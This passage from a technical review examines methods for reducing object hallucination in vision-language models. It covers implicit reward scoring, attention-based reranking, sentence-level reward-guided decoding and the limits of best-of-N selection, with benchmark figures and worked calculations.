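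The sign of the typical term depends on which model wrote the text. For responses sampled from some model $\mu$, the average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] = \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

If the starting model wrote the responses, the first term is zero and the average cannot be positive. The average also cannot be positive for any other writer that training has moved the scoring model away from. If the trained model wrote the responses, the second term is zero and the average cannot be negative, so the plain sum would tend to favour longer responses. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work for the bias towards short responses, and the lengths they report come from reranking another model's text.

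Their remedy is to divide by the number of tokens:

$$\bar{r}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

An invented example shows how this can change the winner. Suppose one candidate is a short caption with the false bench. Training has made the word "bench" much less likely there (a log-ratio of −1, or 63% less probable) and left the other nine tokens as they were. The other candidate is a longer caption in which everything is true, but each of its 40 tokens has become about 5% less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scores are:

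| Candidate | Tokens | Log-ratio per token | Sum, times β | Average, times β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with the false bench | 10 | −1 for "bench", 0 for the rest | **−0.10** | −0.010 |
| Long, all true | 40 | −0.05 | −0.20 | **−0.005** |

The sum selects the caption with the bench, and the average selects the true one.

Averaging, however, lets a long response dilute an error. Suppose a third caption has 40 tokens, with the same false "bench" at −1 and the other 39 at zero. Its average is −0.0025 after multiplying by $\beta$, which beats the caption with no errors. Scoring by the proportion of rejected claims dilutes a single rejected claim in the same way. RLAIF-V builds its training pairs from a count of errors but ranks candidates by an average, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether averaging undoes some of the benefit of counting.

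### Reranking models that were not trained

The score needs only the image and the text of a response, so one model can score another model's responses. Yu and colleagues used their 12-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model, trained from OmniLMM, to rerank descriptions by LLaVA 1.5 7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, neither of which had RLAIF-V training. For both models, reranking raised the share of Object HalBench descriptions without a hallucinated object.

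The team compared the log-ratio with two simpler scores, the perplexity of each response under the trained model and under OmniLMM. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\left( -\frac{1}{T} \log \pi(y \mid x) \right)$$

A low perplexity means that the model finds the text likely. The two baselines turn out to be the two halves of the self-feedback score, because

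$$\bar{r}(x,y) = \beta \big( \log \mathrm{PPL}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) - \log \mathrm{PPL}_{\theta}(y) \big)$$

The difference between the two models' scores worked considerably better than either score alone. Both models assign high probability to ordinary phrasing, so choosing the response with the highest probability under the trained model partly rewards such phrasing. Subtracting the other model's score removes much of this effect. The comparison also rules out the possibility that any score from a larger model would have worked as well.

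When LLaVA 1.5 supplied 64 candidates per prompt, the descriptions chosen by the plain sum were 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples. Dividing the sum by length made the chosen descriptions 3.9 words longer than ordinary samples, so selection was no longer reducing hallucination by favoring short descriptions. The longer descriptions may still have mentioned fewer of the objects in the image, which Object HalBench does not measure.

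The practical value of this set-up is less obvious, because a developer who can run the scoring model could have it write the description instead. The scoring model hallucinated an object in only 4.5% of its own descriptions, compared with 54.5% for LLaVA 1.5 and 40.4% for Qwen-VL-Chat. Reranking makes sense if the developer has to keep the answering model, for example because it is better at something else.

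### How well implicit rewards generalize

Researchers call the log-ratio an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model is a language model with a small added output layer that turns the model's internal representation of a response into a number. Developers can train both kinds on the same pairs with the same loss, which allows a direct comparison. The main comparisons use text-only models.

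Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on three preference datasets, using two Gemma models and one Mistral model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often each model scored the preferred response above the other. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On pairs from five other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate more than 90% of the time. The implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower in the worst case.

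Lin and colleagues also kept the prompts and changed only the source of the responses, taking them from Llama 3 8B. The implicit model again did worse. This setup is close to the RLAIF-V transfer experiment.

The gap also affected further training. The team trained Gemma 2B for two more rounds, using either the explicit or the implicit reward model to label new pairs. Gemma's win rate against GPT-4 on an instruction-following benchmark rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

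Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to implicit models' reliance on particular words. They analyze how one training step on a pair of responses changes the reward of another response. For an explicit model, the change depends on how similar the responses' internal representations are, and these tend to reflect meaning. For an implicit model, it also depends on whether the responses share tokens, and raising the reward of one response can even lower the reward of a paraphrase.

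In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. When the team reworded the responses, the explicit models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

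With larger and more varied datasets the gap was smaller, and in some cases it reversed. The table gives average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
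| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did better when they moved from chat to mathematics and code, so they don't generalize worse in every situation. They did worst when the content was familiar but the wording was new.

Razin and colleagues found evidence against another explanation for the gap, that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses, which is harder than recognizing them. They used a graph puzzle whose valid solutions are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model told valid solutions from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy but never produced a valid one. A model can therefore be useful for ranking descriptions it could not have written.

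They also tested judges that score a response by the probability a model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the response is good. RLAIF-V's labeller checks single claims in a similar way. These judges behaved much like the explicit reward models, which suggests that direct claim checks may be more robust to new wording than the log-ratio is.

A newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), gives a similar result. It tests whether reward models can pick the response whose style suits the prompt, such as a terse legal definition or a chatty explanation for teenagers. Zhou and Li compared an explicit reward model with a DPO-trained model from the same 8-billion-parameter family. The explicit model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and the DPO model's log-ratio 55.4%, where guessing would give 50%. In choosing the best of four responses, the explicit model was right 39.3% of the time and the log-ratio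 31.1%, where guessing would give 25%. The responses differ only in style, so the benchmark doesn't test faithfulness.

All three comparisons used the log-ratio without dividing by length. In RMGAP, where some responses are deliberately terse and others verbose, a bias towards short text could explain part of the gap. The results therefore give reason for caution about RLAIF-V's score but do not reliably measure its performance.

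For image descriptions, training might lower the score of "bench" but not that of "wooden seat." This should matter least when a model ranks its own samples, since these resemble the responses in its training pairs, and more when it ranks text by LLaVA 1.5 or Qwen-VL-Chat. Reranking with the score still improved both models' outputs, but Yu and colleagues did not rerank the same candidates with an explicit reward model or with claim checks, so the experiment doesn't show how much better a different score would have done.

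### Confidence scores that hardly use the image

A score for visual faithfulness should change when the image does. *LOOKBACK* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for Self-Certainty, which measures how far a model's predictions at each token are from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. A high value means the model was confident about the next token.

One experiment used 1,000 visual questions and 1,000 image-description tasks, with 25 candidate responses to each from LLaVA 1.5 7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each candidate received two scores, one with the image and one without it. The same candidate ranked first both times in 36% to 64% of cases, depending on the model and task. Two unrelated rankings would have the same top candidate 4% of the time.

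This figure alone doesn't show that the score ignores the image. The top choice changed in at least a third of cases, and two versions of a score that both favour fluent text would agree more often than chance anyway. Cho and colleagues got stronger evidence by keeping LLaVA 1.5's candidates fixed and replacing the image with a random one before scoring. Self-Certainty lost about half of its advantage over a random choice of candidate on the visual questions, but none of it on the descriptions. The F1 score for objects in the descriptions was 73.5 with the right image, 73.6 with the wrong one, and 71.5 for a random choice.

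The model's confidence can improve selection even when the score is computed without the image. The candidates were generated from the image, so their text already carries some information about it, and a coherent description may be more accurate on average.

The team's remedy uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each prediction draws on each earlier token. The image enters the model as a sequence of tokens too, so one can measure how much of the attention goes to it. For the $t$-th token of a response, the visual lookback score is the share of attention on the image tokens, averaged over the model's $L$ layers and the $H$ attention heads in each:

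$$A_t = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{k \in \mathcal{P}_v} a_{t,k}^{(\ell,h)}$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_v$ is the set of positions that hold image tokens, and $a_{t,k}^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ gives to position $k$. Nouns, adjectives and numbers had above-average lookback scores and below-average certainty, while function words such as "the" and "and" had the reverse.

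LookBack combines this with the probability $p_t$ of each token:

$$S(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t \big( \log p_t + \alpha \log A_t \big), \qquad q_t = \frac{A_t^{\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} A_j^{\lambda}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much a token's score rises with its attention to the image, and $\lambda$ sets how much more weight image-related tokens get in the average. With $\lambda = 1.5$, a token with twice the attention share of another gets about 2.8 times the weight. If both constants are zero, the score is the average log-probability, which ranks responses in the same order as the perplexity baseline in RLAIF-V. The weights add up to one, so length alone does not raise a response's score.

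Cho and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, choosing among 5 or 25 candidates. The table gives the average of the eight results for each model, using accuracy for questions and F1 for descriptions:

| Model | Random choice | Self-Certainty | LookBack | LookBack's gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 60.2 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.0 | 67.8 | 69.9 | 3.0 points |
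| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 | 70.8 | 72.3 | 3.3 points |

LookBack had the highest average of the five methods for every model. The constants differed between models, but using a single setting for all three lowered scores by only 0.2 points on average. When the team gave the scorer a random image, LookBack lost 90% of its advantage on descriptions and more than all of it on questions, so most of its benefit depends on the image.

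With 25 candidates, LookBack raised F1 on COCO descriptions by 2.9 points for LLaVA 1.5, 2.1 for Qwen2.5-VL and only 0.4 for InternVL3. On HallusionBench, a set of questions whose images can contradict what a model would predict without them, it did slightly worse than a random choice for InternVL3. On LLaVA 1.5's COCO descriptions, LookBack reached an F1 of 74.4, well below the 90.6 that always picking the best of the 25 would have given.

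F1 counts missing objects as well as false ones, so these figures do not measure the reduction in hallucination alone. Where LookBack and Self-Certainty chose different descriptions, human annotators preferred LookBack's choice in 50% of judgements and Self-Certainty's in 35%.

A model can attend to the image and still misread it. Cho and colleagues found that the remaining errors were concentrated in relations and comparisons, where the response mentions the right things but misstates how they relate or compare. The method needs access to the model's attention weights, so it can't be used with models available only through a commercial interface.

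Yu and colleagues did not report an image-removal test for the self-feedback score, and the Self-Certainty results can't replace one. The self-feedback score subtracts the starting model's log-probability, which should cancel much of the plain fluency that a confidence score measures. But training could also have taught the model which words are risky in general. If the labeller often rejected "bench" after "sitting on a", DPO may have made that word less likely for every photograph, including those with a bench. The log-ratio would then lower the score for mentioning a bench whether or not one was present, and Object HalBench would still show an improvement.

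The random-image test would help separate these explanations. One could keep LLaVA 1.5's 64 candidates, give both OmniLMM and the trained model an unrelated photograph, and measure how much of the gain over a random choice remains.

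## Scoring sentence by sentence during generation

Best-of-N selection accepts or rejects a response as a whole, so one false sentence can rule out a description whose other sentences are all true. The alternative is to sample several possible next sentences while the model is still writing, score each one together with the text so far, keep the best and continue from there.

### The MRGD algorithm

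Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, apply this idea to image descriptions. Their method, multimodal reward-guided decoding or MRGD, works as follows:

1. Start with an empty response.
2. Sample $k$ continuations from the model, each $T$ sentences long.
3. Score each continuation together with the text already chosen.
4. Append the continuation with the highest score and discard the rest.
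5. Go back to step 2, unless the chosen text contains the end marker.

If $T$ is larger than the number of sentences in any response, every continuation is a complete response and the loop runs only once. This is best-of-N selection with $N = k$. If $T = 1$, selection happens after every sentence.

A rough calculation shows why choosing early can help. Suppose a description has six sentences, each sampled sentence has a 40% chance of containing an error regardless of what came before, and the scorer is perfect. The chance of ending up with a description free of errors is then

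$$1 - (1 - 0.6^6)^{30} \approx 0.76 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1 - 0.4^5)^6 \approx 0.94$$

for the best of 30 whole responses and for five samples per sentence, respectively. The second method fails only if all five samples for some sentence contain an error, and it generates about as much text as five whole responses.

Real errors are not independent and scorers make mistakes, but scoring sentence by sentence also did better in experiments. On COCO, choosing among five samples per sentence gave a lower mention-level hallucination rate than choosing among 30 whole answers with the same reward model.

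### A hallucination score and a coverage score

MRGD scores a partial response $y$ with a weighted sum:

$$s(x, y) = w\, r_{\mathrm{hal}}(x, y) + (1 - w)\, r_{\mathrm{rec}}(x, y)$$

The first score, $r_{\mathrm{hal}}$, comes from an explicit reward model. The team added an output layer to PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, and trained it on pairs in which the preferred response has no hallucinations or fewer of them. For a pair with scores $r_w$ and $r_l$, the loss is

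$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) + (r_w - 1)^2 + r_l^2$$

The first term teaches the model which response is better. The other two terms pull the preferred response's score towards 1 and the rejected response's score towards 0, which keeps the scores on a scale where they can be added to coverage. The finished model ranked 82% of held-out pairs correctly, but only 68% of pairs from VL-Feedback, which was not in its training data. It gives the text a single score and does not check separate claims.

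The second score, $r_{\mathrm{rec}}$, estimates coverage. An object detector lists the objects in the image, a grammatical tagger picks out the objects named in the text, and a program matches the two lists by similarity of meaning:

$$r_{\mathrm{rec}} = \frac{\text{number of named objects that match a detected object}}{\text{number of detected objects}}$$

This works for new photographs, which have no reference caption. The estimate is crude because, on COCO images, only 63% of the objects the detector reported were correct, and it found only 56% of the objects present. Two words for the same object, such as "boat" and "ship", can also both add to the score.

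### Results on LLaVA 1.5

Mañas and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.5 7B on 5,000 COCO images and about 1,000 AMBER images, with 30 samples per sentence:

| Setting | COCO: mentioned objects that are false | COCO: descriptions with a hallucination | COCO: coverage | AMBER: descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 15.05% | 48.94% | 81.30% | 31.8% | 49.3% |
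| MRGD, w = 1 | 4.53% | 18.19% | 76.04% | 15.9% | 52.4% |
| MRGD, w = 0.5 | 5.34% | 22.54% | 78.63% | 25.4% | 60.8% |
| MRGD, w = 0.25 | 7.67% | 32.63% | 81.56% | 37.7% | 63.8% |
| MRGD, w = 0 | 24.20% | 73.42% | 85.23% | 65.0% | 64.3% |

With the hallucination score alone ($w = 1$), false mentions on COCO fell by more than two thirds and coverage fell by about five points. Equal weights recovered half of the lost coverage and raised false mentions by less than one point. With the coverage score alone ($w = 0$), nearly a quarter of the mentioned objects were false, because that score does not penalize invented objects.

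For example, given a photograph of an otter beside two frisbees, greedy decoding produced "a brown bear". With $w = 1$, the description correctly identified the otter but called the frisbees only "circular objects". With $w = 0$, it named both the otter and the frisbees but also added a boat that was not in the photograph.

At $w = 0.25$, MRGD did better than greedy decoding on all three COCO measures, so some of the improvement came without reducing coverage. But the same weight raised the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination, so a setting that works on one set of images may not suit another. The detector found an average of 21.4 objects per COCO image and 9.9 per AMBER image, so naming one more object adds about 0.05 to the coverage score on COCO and 0.10 on AMBER. The same $w$ therefore favours coverage more strongly on AMBER.

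When the team replaced the trained reward model with SigLIP, an off-the-shelf model that measures how well a text matches an image, false mentions on COCO at $w = 1$ rose to 7.19% and coverage fell to 73.71%. SigLIP can read only 64 tokens, so it scored each new sentence without the earlier ones, which may account for part of the difference. MRGD also reduced hallucination in two newer models, SmolVLM-2 and Llama 3.2 Vision, though by less.

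### Reusing RLAIF-V's training pairs

Mañas and colleagues trained their original reward model on four datasets, including the human comparisons by Sun and colleagues and the corrected responses from RLHF-V. Adding the 83,000 preference pairs from RLAIF-V, more than twice as many as in the original mix, made the reward model worse. At $w = 0.5$, false mentions on COCO rose from 5.34% to 7.83%, and coverage fell from 78.63% to 77.54%. When they also removed POVID, another of the original datasets, false mentions rose to 8.17%.

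All these figures are still far below the 15.05% of greedy decoding, so the pairs did not ruin the reward model. But the same pairs had made RLAIF-V's own models much more faithful, so one might have expected them to help here too.

The loss may be part of the reason. In an RLAIF-V pair, the preferred response may have two rejected claims and the other three. DPO uses only the ranking of the two responses, which is correct. MRGD's loss also pulls the preferred response towards a score of 1, as if it had no rejected claims.

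Another possible reason is that RLAIF-V labels whole responses whose wording differs throughout. The label doesn't show which sentence is at fault, whereas MRGD must choose between single sentences. In RLHF-V, the two responses differ mainly in the segments that annotators corrected, which gives the reward model a more precise signal. The team did not test either explanation. The amount of data is a less likely cause, because their training procedure drew about equally from each dataset.

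The result is a reason not to assume that good training pairs make a good inference reward. It does not show that claim checks would fail as a reward, because the reward model was trained only on which response won, not on the verdicts on its claims. A developer could instead run the labeller on every candidate sentence. The candidates share the earlier text, so only the claims in the new sentence would affect the choice.

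Counting rejected claims would again favour text that makes few claims. The problem would be worse here because the search could choose a sentence like "The scene feels peaceful" at every step, so the search would also need a coverage score.

### Predicting the quality of later sentences

A true sentence can still lead the model towards a false one. *Scaling Inference-Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual Comprehension* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces a vision value model (VisVM) that estimates how good the rest of the description will be.

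VisVM starts from the describing model itself, with an added layer that outputs one number. Its training data are pairs of consecutive sentences $y_i$ and $y_{i+1}$ from sampled descriptions of an image $I$. The reward $r_i$ for a sentence is its similarity to the image according to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Training brings the predicted value $V$ close to a target:

$$V(y_i, I) \approx r_i + \gamma\, V(y_{i+1}, I), \qquad \gamma = 0.9$$

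This is temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. Applying the formula repeatedly gives $r_1 + 0.9\, r_2 + 0.81\, r_3 + \dots$, so later sentences count, but less than the current one. As an invented example, suppose one candidate has a similarity of 0.27 and usually leads to two sentences at 0.20, while another has 0.26 and usually leads to two at 0.26. The first candidate has the higher CLIP similarity, but the second has the higher weighted sum over the three sentences, 0.70 against 0.61.

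The search samples six candidates for each sentence and keeps the one with the highest value. The team compared it with other methods on LLaVA-NeXT 7B, using 500 COCO images for the first two measures:

| Method | Descriptions with a hallucinated object | Mentioned objects that are false | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 32.4% | 5.9% | 52% | 63.9% |
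| Best of 30, chosen by GPT-4o | 27.1% | 5.2% | 45% | 65.3% |
| Sentence search with CLIP | 28.4% | 5.5% | 49% | 66.1% |
| Sentence search with VisVM | 26.2% | 4.6% | 39% | 66.8% |
| Monte Carlo tree search with CLIP | 25.9% | 4.7% | 37% | 67.3% |

VisVM did better than best-of-30 selection on every measure, although on COCO the difference was less than one point. The two methods differ in both the scorer and the time of scoring, so this comparison is weaker evidence for early scoring than MRGD's test with a single reward model. The CLIP row is a cleaner test of looking ahead because its search is otherwise the same as VisVM's, and VisVM improved on all four figures in that row. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores several branches before settling on a sentence, used no learned value model and did about as well as VisVM.

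The benefit builds up over many choices. When VisVM selected only one sentence and greedy decoding finished the description, 30.9% of descriptions contained a hallucinated object, against 31.6% when CLIP selected the sentence. This is a difference of three or four descriptions out of 500. The full search also helped two stronger models, with a value model trained for each. For Qwen2-VL 7B, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 30.8% to 24.5% and coverage rose from 69.4% to 73.5%.

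The team then used the search to write 9,215 descriptions and fine-tuned the original models on them with ordinary supervised training, without preference pairs. Afterwards, 22.6% of LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 26.2% when using the search. Qwen2-VL's rate after fine-tuning was 21.4%. Fine-tuning LLaVA-NeXT on its own greedy descriptions gave a rate of 33.2%, so training on more of its own text was not enough to match these results.

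The fine-tuned models also improved on seven tests of general visual understanding, by an average of 5.5% for LLaVA-NeXT and 1.8% for Qwen2-VL. But LLaVA-NeXT's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 44%, worse than the 39% it reached with the search. The evaluation after fine-tuning did not include coverage, so the lower rates on COCO may partly reflect descriptions that mention less.

### Intervening at the start of a phrase

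A sentence may contain several claims, so a search could also choose smaller units. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, split 500 LLaVA 1.5 captions into phrases and found that hallucinated words were most common at the start of a phrase. They attribute this to the model turning to something new in the image. The pattern may also reflect grammar, if phrases tend to name their object early.

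Phase-wise self-reward decoding (PSRD) gets its reward from yes-no checks much like RLAIF-V's. To collect descriptions with more errors, its developers gave LLaVA 1.5 noisy images and prompts that invite speculation. They then asked LLaVA 1.5 whether each phrase matched the clean image. The resulting labels agreed with those from AMBER's evaluation tool in 87% of 3,407 cases.

Asking such questions during generation would be slow, so the team trained CLIP to reproduce the answers. Training gives a pair of phrases more weight if LLaVA 1.5 was confident about both. The weight is 0.81 when its confidence in each verdict is 90%, and 0.36 when it is 60%. The resulting reward is the similarity between a phrase and the image.

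For each new phrase, PSRD tries up to five different first tokens and accepts the first phrase whose reward passes a threshold. If none passes, it adds visual contrastive decoding, which compares the model's predictions for the real image with those for a distorted copy and favours tokens that depend on the real one. PSRD runs a small trial to estimate how strong this correction must be. For example, if the threshold is 30 and a strength of 0.5 raises the reward from 26 to 28, another 0.5 should be enough, and PSRD adds 10% to be safe. If no setting succeeds, it uses the best of the five original phrases.

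On AMBER, PSRD had these effects:

| Model | Mentioned objects that are false | Descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 7.8% → 3.9% | 36.4% → 20.1% | 51.0% → 48.2% |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 6.7% → 4.7% | 28.8% → 24.1% | 49.4% → 52.0% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 8.4% → 4.4% | 31.1% → 20.9% | 46.4% → 47.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 7.1% → 4.7% | 37.6% → 21.1% | 55.8% → 45.3% |

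LLaVA-NeXT's coverage falls by more than ten points, though Zhang and colleagues call the loss slight. Some of that model's lower hallucination rate therefore probably comes from naming fewer objects. The reward for all four models came from LLaVA 1.5 7B. A reward model trained on LLaVA-NeXT's own answers gave no substantial gain, which suggests self-checking does not work equally well for every model.

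LLaVA 1.5 7B hallucinated much less when PSRD began at the start of a phrase than when it began at a random point in the first half and kept the words already written. With the earlier start, 3.9% of the objects the model mentioned were false, compared with 6.1%, and 20.1% of its descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 33.6%. When PSRD starts later, the model may already have written the false word.

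The published comparison with MRGD contains an error. The figures that Zhang and colleagues list for MRGD on LLaVA 1.5 match those that Mañas and colleagues reported for SmolVLM-2. MRGD's actual results on LLaVA 1.5 at $w = 1$ are better than PSRD's on all three measures. Of the objects mentioned, 3.4% were false, 15.9% of descriptions contained a hallucination, and coverage was 52.4%. However, PSRD needs no human-labelled preferences and tries far fewer candidates.

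### Where partial scoring breaks

A fragment such as "A woman sitting on a" makes no checkable claim. Mañas and colleagues wait for a full stop before scoring because a half-written word or sentence can lower the score of a good continuation. They leave rewards for incomplete text to future work.

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only to rank full responses may give arbitrary scores to partial ones, because the training loss does not directly constrain those scores. MRGD's hallucination model was also trained on full responses. A description that stops after a complete sentence still resembles a short full response, which may explain why the method works in practice.

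One remedy is to train on openings as well, giving each opening the label of the response it came from. But if a response begins with three true sentences and loses because of the fourth, its true opening is labeled as losing too. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) points out that a model trained this way can prefer an opening that leads only to poor responses over one that leads to the best response. Another remedy is to complete every candidate before scoring it, but *GenARM* (2024) notes that this substantially increases the computation needed for generation.

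Sentences that depend on other sentences are also hard to score. "The other one is pink" cannot be judged without knowing what "the other one" refers to. A scorer that reads all the text so far can work this out, but VisVM scores a single sentence with the image. No scorer can check a sentence against text that has not been generated yet. "There are three people in the room" may seem fine until the model goes on to describe four, and "Several things lie on the table" is vague only if no list follows.

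MRGD and VisVM also keep one partial response and discard the rest, so they cannot return to a slightly lower-scoring first sentence even if it would have led to a much better description. VisVM's predictions reduce this risk but do not eliminate it.

*Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment* (Deria, Dukre et al., 2025) avoids the problem by reversing the order. Its method, ViMaR, first chooses the best complete description, then rewrites or adds sentences where it is weak. On LLaVA-NeXT, 23.1% of ViMaR's descriptions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 26.2% of VisVM's. ViMaR's value model also used a different reward and about twice as much training data as VisVM's, so the new order may not explain the whole improvement.

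A model can also backtrack during generation. Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, but Verify*, trained models to mark each phrase as confident or unconfident. When the probability of the unconfident mark passes a threshold, the software goes back to the last confident phrase and samples again. If several attempts fail, it goes back to the last sentence boundary, and if attempts from there also fail, it outputs the text with a warning.

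The results depend heavily on the threshold. With a lenient threshold, the share of LLaVA 1.5's descriptions on AMBER that contained a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 30.4%, and coverage rose slightly. A strict threshold cut the share to 10.2%, but coverage fell from 51.0% to 26.9%. For a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 3B, the share fell only slightly, from 35.9% to 34.4%.

The method in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes back only as far as the doubtful word. Each time the model names an object, a small classifier uses the model's attention weights to estimate the risk that the object is invented. If the risk is high, the software deletes the name, blocks it and its synonyms, and lets the model continue. On COCO this reduced the share of false mentions by 37% without shortening the captions, and on AMBER it kept 99.6% of the original coverage. Blocking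 a word works for invented objects, but it can't correct a false statement about real ones, such as a caption that puts a cup on the wrong side of a plate.

The CHAIR benchmark becomes unreliable on a current model. *CLOSE* (2026), a verifier that works during generation, reduced CHAIR's count of hallucinated mentions in 500 Qwen3-VL-8B captions from 440 to 137, while the average length hardly changed (from 318 to 309 words). But most of the original 440 were not hallucinations. In 80 cases, for example, CHAIR had counted the colour orange as the fruit. Two rounds of blind checks against the images agreed that the object was absent in only 58 of the 440 cases, and in none of the 137 that remained after *CLOSE* was applied.

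## How the gain grows with more candidates and where it stops

Best-of-N selection fails if every candidate contains a hallucination, or if the score ranks an unfaithful candidate above a faithful one. A larger sample is more likely to include a faithful candidate, but it doesn't make the scorer more accurate and can make the scorer's mistakes more damaging.

### The chance of sampling a faithful answer

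Suppose each sample is faithful with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $N$ samples are then unfaithful with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that at least one is faithful is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

*RSRCC* (2026), a benchmark about changes in satellite images, uses this formula to justify best-of-N selection for its annotations. On Object HalBench, 45.5% of LLaVA 1.5 7B's descriptions contained no hallucinated objects. With $p = 0.455$, the formula gives a 70% chance of at least one such description among two candidates, 91% among four and 99% among eight.

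These figures are too optimistic because samples for the same image tend to repeat the same hallucinations. If a photograph leads the model to hallucinate a bench in one sample, it will probably do so in the next, since the image, the weights and the usual word patterns are the same. The formula holds for a single photograph with its own $p$, but not for a set of photographs when $p$ is their average.

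In an invented case, half the photographs are easy ($p = 0.9$) and half are hard ($p = 0.01$), so the average is still 0.455. With eight candidates, nearly every easy photograph gets a faithful description, but only 8% of the hard ones do. The overall figure is 54%, compared with 99% if every photograph had $p = 0.455$. Even 64 candidates raise it only to 74%.

### A checker that makes mistakes

Now suppose that a checker passes 90% of faithful answers and 20% of unfaithful ones (both rates are invented). The software returns a random answer from those that pass, or a random candidate if none do. With $p = 0.455$, the chance that a passed answer is faithful is

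$$\frac{0.455 \times 0.9}{0.455 \times 0.9 + 0.545 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.4095}{0.5185} \approx 0.79$$

The expected share of passed answers that are faithful does not depend on the number of candidates, $N$. More candidates produce more passed answers, but on average 21% of them are still unfaithful. For a model with $p = 0.895$, the same calculation gives a faithful share of about 97%.

| Candidates | At least one is faithful, p = 0.455 | Returned answer is faithful, p = 0.455 | Returned answer is faithful, p = 0.895 |
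|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 45.5% | 89.5% |
| 2 | 70% | 63% | 96% |
| 4 | 91% | 75% | 97% |
| 8 | 99% | 79% | 97% |
| 16 | over 99% | 79% | 97% |

Most of the gain comes from the first four candidates. The weaker model gains about 33 points, compared with 8 for the stronger model, but the stronger model's single answer is still more reliable than the weaker model's best selection.

Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is faithful by $0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5$. A better checker raises that factor. If the checker passed only 5% of unfaithful answers, 94% of the answers it passed would be faithful at $p = 0.455$.

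Hard photographs also lower the highest faithfulness rate that reranking can reach. With the same checker and the invented mix of easy and hard photographs, an answer that passes is faithful 98% of the time on the easy ones and 4% on the hard ones, so the average is 51% no matter how many candidates the model samples.

A score with many levels can do better than a pass-or-fail score, because the selected answer usually has a higher score when there are more candidates. This helps only as long as the highest-scoring answers are more faithful than those just below them.

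### Errors that generator and checker share

The 20% pass rate for unfaithful answers is based on the assumption that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the generator's. If one model does both jobs, it may misread a railing as a bench while writing and misread it again while checking. Suppose shared errors raised the pass rate for unfaithful answers to 50%. The ceiling at $p = 0.455$ would then fall from 79% to 60%. RLAIF-V's 12-billion-parameter model could have this problem because OmniLMM checked its own responses.

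Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025), in *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, warn that a model may overrate its own answers. They compared selection by the model's own confidence with selection by an outside model, Gemini 2. The table gives accuracy on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, so it concerns reasoning and not hallucination:

| Model | One step-by-step answer | Best-of-N, own confidence | Best-of-N, Gemini 2 |
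|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.1% | 42.4% | 47.1% |
| Mulberry 8B | 39.0% | 35.7% | 37.1% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 45.2% | 41.9% | 43.3% |

Gemini 2, the outside model, was the better selector in all three cases. But it is also the stronger model, and token probabilities are not the same as the verdict a model gives when asked to judge, so this result doesn't measure how much a model overrates itself. For Mulberry and InternVL2.5, both kinds of selection did worse than a single step-by-step answer.

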